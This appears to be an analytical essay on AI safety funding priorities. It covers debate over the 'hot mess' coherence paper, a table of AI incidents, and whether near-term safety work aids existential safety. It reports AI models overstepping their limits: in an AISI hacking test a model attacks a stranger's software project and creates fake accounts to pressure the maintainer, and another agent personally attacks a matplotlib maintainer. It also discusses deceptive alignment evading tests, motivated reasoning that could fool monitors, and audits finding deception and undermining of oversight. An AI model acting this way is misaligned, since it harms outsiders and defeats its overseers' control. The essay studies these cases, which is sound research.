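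Sohl-Dickstein thinks the first model would put people in a much better position, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ between copies and over time. Copies with different goals would find it harder to work together. But the main measurements compare separate runs and don't show whether the errors within one run serve a common purpose. An agent that chose a different harmful goal in every run would score as less coherent than one that always chose the same goal, but might be just as dangerous in any single run.

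Another objection in the critique is that the paper confuses a lack of ability with a wrong aim. The smallest imitation optimisers missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, and nobody would call them misaligned. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia also has a large bias without pursuing a wrong goal. The agents in *Capable but Unreliable* that failed the same way every time are another example. A high bias is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal unless other evidence rules out ignorance.

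The third objection concerns deception, which RobertM believes the paper assumes away. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want, which counts as bias. This would be true if the experiment captured the harmful outcome. RobertM replies that such systems would look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers were measuring them, which seems right. If a model were deceptively aligned, the researchers would record only its honest mistakes. If it misbehaved in one run out of a hundred, almost all of that would count as variance under the arithmetic above.

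David Johnston gave the best defence of the paper's relevance in the comments on the critique. He argued that a system that had taken Soares's sharp left turn would be good at achieving its goals, so it should usually fail in the same way, like the agent that ran past the coin. If models' errors in unfamiliar situations are scattered, that is some evidence against Soares. Johnston thought a well-calibrated summary would call the existing evidence "extremely weak", and another commenter pointed out that a good strategy is sometimes random, as in games where a predictable player loses. Still, Johnston identified a consequence of the sharp left turn that researchers could look for in advance, which Soares had struggled to find.

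### What the researchers changed

One member of the team replied to the critique, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing term and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligence. This member said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team hadn't studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run are related. Sohl-Dickstein later apologised for the accompanying blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, but defended the paper.

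The revised blog post words its conclusion more carefully, calling the results "a piece of evidence" rather than "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents. A new paragraph on limitations explains that the method needs clear targets, such as correct answers or software tests, so it can't measure much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

The paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, changed less. Its abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, uses the term "error incoherence" and notes that the effect of model size depends on the task as well as the experiment. But it keeps the prediction that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. RobertM's objections apply most strongly to that prediction, and a clearer name for the measure doesn't answer them.

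### Accidents and badly chosen rewards

Hägele and colleagues want more attention to unpredictable accidents, and their results support measures such as checking an agent's work before it does anything irreversible. But they also conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important. Both are alignment problems, so the prediction of industrial accidents isn't a clear reason for a funder to move research posts out of alignment.

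Their reason is that bias has two sources. A model may fail to learn the objective its developers trained it on, or the developers may have trained it on the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues believe the second source was negligible in their experiments, because the questions had correct answers and the software had tests. Real work often has neither. They worry that where developers choose a poor objective, this second source would cause most of the error as models became more capable, because variance and the other source of bias would shrink towards zero.

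So when a job's goal is hard to specify, the paper gives a reason to expect the most capable models to fail consistently, which is nearly the opposite of its main prediction. A funder who accepted all of its reasoning might shift alignment money from work on goals that a model develops against its training to work on goals that developers reward by mistake, but the paper gives much less support for cutting alignment's share of the budget.

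## What kinds of harm have AI systems caused or shown in tests?

Hägele and colleagues used exam questions and small experiments to predict how AI systems will fail. By late 2026 there were also real incidents to examine, as well as tests that came closer to ordinary use. Someone dividing a safety budget can ask of each case whether better-aligned goals would have prevented it:

| Case | What went wrong | Would better-aligned goals have prevented it? |
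|---|---|---|
| A model attacks a stranger's software project during a security test | The model went far beyond its task | Probably, but so could tighter limits on internet access |
| A team of AI agents builds medical software | No agent took responsibility for the whole | Perhaps not, since the same model did better alone |
| Several people's AI agents share a budget or a calendar | The agents coordinated badly | Only in part |
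| Russian and Iranian groups run influence campaigns | People used a chatbot to deceive the public | Only if the chatbot had refused its users |
| Beginners try laboratory biology with AI help | Nothing measurable, as the AI made no significant difference | There was no harm to prevent |
| A US strike hits a school in Minab, Iran | The role of AI is disputed | Nobody outside the investigation can tell yet |

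### A model that went beyond its task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

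AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. That model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Several things besides the model's goals contributed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going out of bounds. But that mistake can't be the whole explanation, since in other runs the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

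Mythos 5 was still trying to solve the challenge the testers had set. Its failure is closer to that of the boat that kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race than to that of a system secretly pursuing its own goal. A model that respected the limits of its task would have stopped, so this is evidence for more work on alignment. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will develop goals unrelated to their instructions and hide them.

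#### The replay

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI with a simulated internet. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

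After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section saying not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would normally put such an order in the instructions rather than in a summary, where a model may give it less weight.

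Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes for very poor reasons. In 12% of its answers to a direct question, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found, in every model they analysed, supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the job, but they couldn't check this because they had no details of the training.

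The replay supports Soares's worry that an AI system that answers moral questions well may still behave badly once it becomes more capable. Mythos 5 also behaved worse than its answers suggested, even without a sudden jump in ability, so a developer who had only asked it questions would have been too optimistic.

Bad reasoning of this kind can also weaken monitoring. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. This would be a common-cause failure even if the model wasn't trying to fool anyone.

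Everything that limited the damage in July came from outside the model. A maintainer read the code carefully, a member of the public opened it only in a sealed-off environment, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI admits that worse damage was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. It has since tightened its controls and argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

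#### Other models

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether they would try to attack someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs in which it attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
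| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom have the same score for what seem to be different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. If so, GPT-5.5 might have behaved worse if it had been more capable or the attack had been easier.

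The fall from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models may reflect both progress in alignment and a better ability to guess when they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might be more careful in a real network, but its attacks were still outside its instructions.

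Similar conduct has occurred outside tests. Anthropic describes a case in which the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting software package, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to get the decision reversed.

### Agents that leave the problem to each other

The agents in the UK test did too much. Agents working in teams sometimes do too little.

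In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents, one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

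With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of software built by teams of agents was 59 percentage points lower than that of software built by a single agent. But when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, teams using the same model did only 3 points worse than a single agent. The gap on one task was therefore a poor guide to the gap on the other, and tests of single agents alone would not have shown either.

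Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

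Giving the agents a group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to name one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the software, and to write a document setting out what safety required. Together, these changes brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task. The lead seems to have helped by getting the team to test and repair its software, and the document by making everyone's choices more cautious.

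Since the team and the single agent used the same model, more of the usual alignment training might not have closed the gap between them. Srinivasan and colleagues call such training an "incomplete safety investment" for teams. Someone who favours a concentrated focus could reply that an agent that really cared about the patients would have checked the software, no matter whose job it was. That's plausible, but training for it would be risky, because agents that readily step outside their assignments can also cause harm, as Mythos 5 did. Giving one agent clear responsibility for the check avoids having to make all of them bolder.

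The study tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary work. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one.

#### When each agent has its own user

A team working for one employer can appoint a safety lead. This is harder when the agents belong to different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator serving everyone with groups in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five models in four settings, and in each setting the coordinator generally did better than agents that could message each other:

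- **A shared computing budget.** Researchers' agents had to decide whose jobs to run. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they couldn't.
- **A queue for releasing software.** Four agents needed to get their users' repairs in before a deadline. Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best feasible value, against 92% for the coordinator.
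- **A fully booked clinic.** Agents for urgent patients had to move routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%.
- **A group order or booking.** One user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The coordinator met such requests about twice as often.

The causes varied. With a shared budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to sixteen. In the group orders, the request nearly always went to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

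The remedies varied too, and several had little to do with goals. In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that stopped an agent from paying until it had read its messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it. In the clinic, firmer instructions to the agents raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's.

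When agents shared a budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Total results were usually higher in runs with such interference than in runs of the same scenario without it, so avoiding it would not necessarily have improved the group's results. An agent designer would have to decide how much weight to give one user's wishes against everyone's, which is partly a question of alignment and partly one of fair rules.

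Groups of AI agents can do badly because their members respond in the same way, a problem that testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. With two of the models tested, groups completed noticeably more work when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a related problem in simulated traffic, where mixed groups of people and agents had lower total costs than agents alone.

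None of these group failures was close to a catastrophe, but they are still a reason for funders to look beyond the goals of individual models, particularly as companies deploy agents in settings that nobody designed as a whole.

### People who misuse AI

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes what the company found. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments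 on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

ChatGPT did what these users wanted, so making it more obedient would not have helped. Training it to refuse might have helped, but a request for a fake memo can look much like a novelist's request. Campaigns are easier to recognise by monitoring patterns of activity across many accounts. The campaigns also used traditional methods, and it isn't clear how much less they would have achieved without ChatGPT.

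Biological misuse is the most feared kind. By 2025 the leading models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but few studies had tested whether they would help a beginner do laboratory work, and those studies were short or involved no more than ten people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

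This is good evidence that a model's high score on a written test doesn't mean it can turn a beginner into a competent biologist, but it doesn't prove that the models gave no help. Suppose 4 out of 76 people complete a difficult set of tasks without AI and 8 out of 77 complete it with AI. The success rate has nearly doubled, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, or about the much more capable models released since.

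The influence campaigns are a misuse harm that has already happened, but on a fairly small scale. The biology trial looked at a harm that could be enormous and found no clear sign of it, but the models it tested are now out of date.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest case on this list by far has the least certain connection to AI. During the war on Iran that the US and Israel began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

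According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

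Some of these statements are compatible. The software could have worked as designed and a person could have approved the strike, even if people relied on the system too much. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the work around the clock, each would have had less than half an hour per target. Nobody has published how many people checked the targets or how long they took, so this calculation only illustrates how a human decision can become a formality.

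If the main cause was outdated information about the building, a model with perfect goals could have made the same mistake. The remedies would be newer data, more time for checking and someone with the power to act on warnings, most of which count as systemic safety. If an AI system recommended the target despite signs that it was a school, robustness would matter more. If AI had no part in choosing the target, the case isn't relevant to AI safety budgets. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, a funder shouldn't put much weight on any of these explanations.

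### Why counting incidents can mislead

Together, these cases show that AI systems can go wrong in several ways, and that better goals for individual models would address only some of them. Dividing a budget according to the number of incidents of each kind would be a mistake, partly because nobody knows how often each kind occurs.

Developers can miss incidents involving their own models. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of AI models at work and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. This search missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

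Four cases in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. But the first stage of the scan, which looked for signs of internet access, passed on only about 2% of the transcripts for closer review, so most of the models probably had no opportunity to do anything similar. The rate was one run in five in the UK test, where Mythos 5 had internet access, a hard task and no filters. Neither figure measures the chance that an AI agent in an ordinary office will attack someone.

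Simulation results are inconclusive too. Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 0.3% of Järviniemi and colleagues' runs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions by the same model in about 30% of simulated runs. The two tests measured slightly different things, but a hundredfold difference is a reason not to treat either number as a property of the model.

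The record is also limited to incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects. AISI discovered the July incident because of a security alert, which a more careful agent might not have set off. If the most capable systems were also the best at hiding misconduct, reported incidents could fall even as the danger grew.

Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't show how much each problem contributes to catastrophic risk. Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse for every case of serious unintended conduct by a model. Suppose one in 10 million cases of misuse would grow into a catastrophe, compared with one in 10,000 cases of unintended conduct. Unintended conduct would then cause ten times as much catastrophic risk as misuse, despite being 100 times rarer. If the two chances were swapped, misuse would cause 100,000 times as much risk as unintended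 conduct. The incidents so far can't show which scenario is closer to the truth, because none of them became a catastrophe.

They can still test particular claims. Before 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that a model with ordinary alignment training would deceive a stranger to finish a task, but that doubt is now hard to maintain. Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently capable system would defeat every outside safeguard remains untested. Mythos 5 failed to get past a careful maintainer, but a system much better at deceiving people might succeed.

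## Does work on present-day safety help with more dangerous systems later?

Fixing today's AI systems is worthwhile in itself. Hospitals, for example, need software that catches sepsis, however AI develops over the next ten years. But a funder worried about existential catastrophe also wants to know whether near-term safety work will make much more capable systems safer. Such work could help by producing tools that researchers can adapt later, strengthening safety culture, or building institutions that can respond to larger dangers.

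### Christiano and Casper

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Paul Christiano wrote *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%. He also thought existing models were useful for testing alignment methods. ChatGPT often made up facts and defended them when challenged, so researchers could use it to practise making models honest. Christiano expected honesty to become harder and more important once people could no longer check a model's answers.

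He was worried about alignment's reputation, though. Companies were using alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. If people came to think alignment meant this, those who found the chatbots annoying might turn against all of alignment, including the work meant to stop AI from killing everyone. One reader's comment under the essay suggests the confusion had already begun. The reader complained that alignment now seemed to mean forcing AI to express the correct politics.

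Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, agreed about the backlash but thought the essay's general message needed a reply. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, gave three reasons for working on problems such as self-driving cars, recommender systems and biased software:

- **The harms matter anyway.** People who care about health and poverty should also care about these.
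- **The lessons carry over.** Safe self-driving cars would require better ways of handling unusual events, and good recommender systems would have to distinguish what people want from what they seem to want. Laws on discriminatory AI would establish definitions of harm, and the bureaucracy around them might slow the release of riskier systems.
- **The field needs allies.** Casper had talked to several people outside the existential-risk community who were sympathetic to it but felt that it dismissed their work.

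Casper thought this dismissiveness caused much more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did. The evidence on both sides was thin. A deep learning researcher commented that the community did feel cliquey and that this put people off. Another commenter argued that the people most worth influencing were those building AI, and that many of them saw near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds".

Christiano replied that he agreed with Casper's most important claims but wanted to clarify his own priorities. His research at the time included anomaly detection meant to catch an AI system that could permanently fool people, or one that behaved well only while it knew people were testing it. Readers might mistake this for work on preventing car crashes, but neither problem is likely to be serious in a car. A reviewer who judged the research by its value to cars would find many of its technical choices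 strange, and trying to satisfy that reviewer would make the research worse at its real purpose. Christiano also thought that rules for preventing an AI catastrophe would be extremely different from rules about discrimination or autonomous weapons.

Casper later explained that "separate" in the title meant "disjoint", and accepted that some problems belong only to existential safety. So the disagreement was mostly about how much present-day safety work carries over to existential safety, and that depends on the tool.

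### Which tools carry over?

Casper argued that any misaligned model has some inputs that make it do bad things, so a tool that finds some of these hidden faults should also find others. Backdoors are a good test of this because a face-recognition system with a backdoor and a deceptively aligned model both behave well until something triggers bad behavior.

A person searching for a backdoor can look for a fixed pattern that an attacker chose, such as a piece of jewellery. A deceptive model might misbehave whenever it concluded that nobody could stop it, and many different situations could lead it to that conclusion. Researchers could reuse the general approach, including planting a fault on purpose to see whether a detector finds it, but they would probably need a new way to search.

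In another exchange under Casper's essay, a commenter doubted that a method for detecting whether a language model is telling the truth would help with self-driving cars, because a car that drives badly isn't choosing to. Casper answered that the underlying technique, which compares a model's internal activity on contrasting statements, could have other uses. They more or less agreed that making the technique more reliable would help in many settings, while adding conditions specific to truthfulness would help in few. A funder could apply the same distinction to any near-term project, since work that improves a general method is more likely to be useful later than work that fits the method to one product.

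Christiano was more optimistic about adversarial testing and training, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model fail and developers then train it on the failures. He thought someone could plausibly work on this both to make current systems reliable and to prepare for future ones.

#### From Inspect to Petri

The clearest recent example of a tool carrying over is Inspect, a general framework AISI wrote for testing AI models. Anthropic then used it as the basis for Petri, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. In Petri, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an AI model called the auditor simulates it for the model under test, inventing users and tools. If a line of questioning turns up nothing useful, the auditor can go back and try another. A third model then scores the conversation.

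Anthropic reported running Petri, its automated auditing tool, on 14 frontier models with 111 descriptions of scenarios to test. The models deceived people, undermined oversight and cooperated with human misuse, so one tool found problems from several parts of a broad portfolio.

Inspect didn't provide everything Petri needed, so Anthropic had to supply the auditor, the situations and the scoring rules. Models also often recognise a test and change their behaviour, which ordinary software doesn't do. The AI Security Institute wanted to know whether a model would sabotage safety research, so it built another layer on top of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

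Anthropic later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also maintains Inspect, so that the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with AISI's adversarial testers. This version includes more than 170 ready-made situations.

This shows that general-purpose testing software can save alignment researchers a lot of work. It's weaker evidence that research on cars or image classifiers helps them, because Inspect was already a tool for evaluating advanced AI models. The tool also only finds problems. Researchers still have to work out how to fix them and whether the fixes will last in a more capable model.

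### Alignment research that became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback gave companies a way to make chatbots people liked, though Christiano worked on it with much more capable systems in mind. He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He expected the method to work at first and then fail in important ways, for instance because people would struggle to judge the consequences of an AI's actions. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study those failures and develop better methods, such as debate.

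*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano argued that it is hard to persuade anyone to fix a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, and that building the method shows which predicted flaws are real. He thought the safety community was taking some weak arguments too seriously. He added that debate and several other proposals use many of the same technical components.

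The main objection is that better-behaved models are easier to sell, and the money this brings in speeds up the development of dangerous ones. An essay in Reboot made a similar complaint, that alignment researchers were mostly solving the old problem of building a product people would pay for. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

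A commenter thought this was far too low. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the commenter attributed most of its success to human feedback, estimating that it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano thought people were mainly impressed by a free, easy-to-use chatbot, and that training it to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

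Christiano and the commenter ended up closer than they had started. The commenter was assuming $200–500 billion in total AI investment, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses were about the effect of the whole product, and human feedback was only part of it.

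Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney and notorious for its hostile replies, soon provided a rough comparison. The commenter believed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, human feedback had been commercially important. Another reply in the discussion was that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback didn't. Outsiders knew too little about Sydney's training to settle the matter.

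Christiano was more persuaded by a different objection, that researchers could have let companies develop human feedback when they needed it and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models. Most of the methods he had hoped to build next didn't work well on GPT-3, and they would need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. The early start still produced expertise, but was worth less than he had expected in 2017.

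Practical work can help alignment and speed up AI at the same time. Whether it was worth doing depends on what researchers learned in the extra years. A delay of a few weeks would have been valuable only if people had used the time well.

### Does reliability work change the culture?

Pragmatic AI Safety, the 2022 programme that Hendrycks co-wrote, recommended some research partly for its effect on the researchers. Engineers can ignore the strangest cases if they want a model to be right more often in typical ones, but to make failure extremely rare they must imagine those cases and prepare for them, which is good practice for thinking about disasters. The programme considered research on learning human values necessary too, but less useful at the time for changing the culture.

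Their other argument was about recruitment. Many machine learning researchers in 2022 dismissed talk of extinction, and the most prominent ones were hard to recruit with money, since several had kept university posts although companies would have paid them more. The programme therefore proposed giving researchers interesting, clearly defined tasks with little professional risk, supported by workshops and prizes. Researchers who had done some safety work might then be more willing to accept it as a normal part of their job.

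The evidence for the first argument comes mostly from other industries. Leveson, an engineer who has advised on many dangerous technologies, called safety culture the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. But her judgement concerns factories and aircraft, where people can compare many accidents. Even there, simple comparisons can mislead, because a plant with careful staff may also have newer equipment, and a recent accident can change how staff feel about safety. Nobody can run a controlled trial on existential catastrophes, so the programme relies on factors that have helped in similar settings.

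Events at AI organisations since then give the argument little support. OpenAI had worked on human feedback for years when Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety culture had taken a back seat to products. AISI, whose staff's job is to look for dangerous behaviour, tightened its own test controls only after Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger's project in July 2026. Doing safety work evidently doesn't guarantee careful habits, but neither case proves that reliability work has no effect, since the culture might have been worse without it.

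People at the leading companies do seem to have become more worried. The British prime minister told a parliamentary committee that some of them thought governments needed to intervene because AI was accelerating without guardrails (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The acceleration is a more likely reason for their concern than any training in reliability. Worried employees may also still work for a company that releases models too quickly.

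There's better evidence that concrete tasks attract researchers. When AISI opened a fund for alignment research in 2025, it divided the subject into questions for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a mathematician could easily find the relevant part. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Grants of up to £1 million must have helped, so we can't tell from the response how much the questions themselves mattered. But these tasks were about misaligned AI, which suggests that researchers can now be drawn into alignment without first working on a near-term problem.

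### A broad institute that funds alignment

The fund, called the Alignment Project, is also the best test of whether broad institutions end up helping with goal misalignment. AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a remit from bias and misinformation to the "unlikely but extreme" risk of humanity losing control of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the risks the institute would evaluate: misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control.

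Its first grants were for systemic safety and went to 20 projects in a programme on how AI could disrupt services such as healthcare, finance and energy, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 with more than £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work the year before.

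New partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants. They include:

- **Scientist AI.** The non-profit LawZero is building a version of the system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
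- **Rules and incentives.** Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how to shape an AI system's behaviour through the rules around it, and through what it remembers or deliberately forgets.
- **Predictable training.** Two researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

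The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges for the fund: designing AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and stopping those that do. So even this specialised fund covers both work on improving AI systems' goals and protection against systems whose goals are bad.

AISI, which has a broad remit, put substantial money into alignment. But that remit included loss of control from the beginning, so this isn't an example of officials who cared only about biased software gradually coming to worry about extinction. AISI could offer applicants things a new fund would have lacked, such as alignment experts already on its staff and a government's ability to bring companies and foreign agencies together. The UK government also had a commercial reason to support the project, because it expected solving alignment to make people trust AI enough to use it.

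Alignment also has to compete with such a body's other work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) first said that grant applications would reopen in summer 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to run other academic grants. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, as well as £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An increase in a broad institute's budget may go to cyberdefence or biology rather than alignment.

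Advice may turn out to be a larger benefit than grants. In de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors warned on 29 November 2026 that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed how uncertain they were. Burnham quoted them in Parliament the next day and set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. He also credited Rishi Sunak with founding the institute three years earlier. Burnham had this advice because the government hired technical experts before there were clear signs of danger.

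The warning hasn't yet led to any binding rule. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, which a company could withdraw just when a test mattered most.

The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI's experience therefore supports Casper more on institutions than on techniques, because its staff, contacts and credibility have been useful for new problems, but nobody knows how long its methods will remain useful.

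### Would companies have done it anyway?

Even a tool that is useful for alignment can be a poor use of safety money if a company was about to build it anyway. Chatbot companies have a reason to fix models that mislead users, because they lose customers otherwise, as carmakers do when their cars crash. One reader of Casper's essay thought that near-term work was easiest to justify where a product is very widely used and its maker has little reason to fix it. Recommender systems are an example, because a feed that wastes people's time can still be profitable.

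Christiano always expected someone to develop learning from human feedback eventually, because its commercial value was growing. The commenter who disputed his estimates argued that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only other laboratory focused on making AI more capable that had set up its own version before ChatGPT. If safety researchers brought the method forward by a year or two, they deserve credit for what people learned in that time and blame for any harm from the faster progress, but not credit or blame for everything the method has done since.

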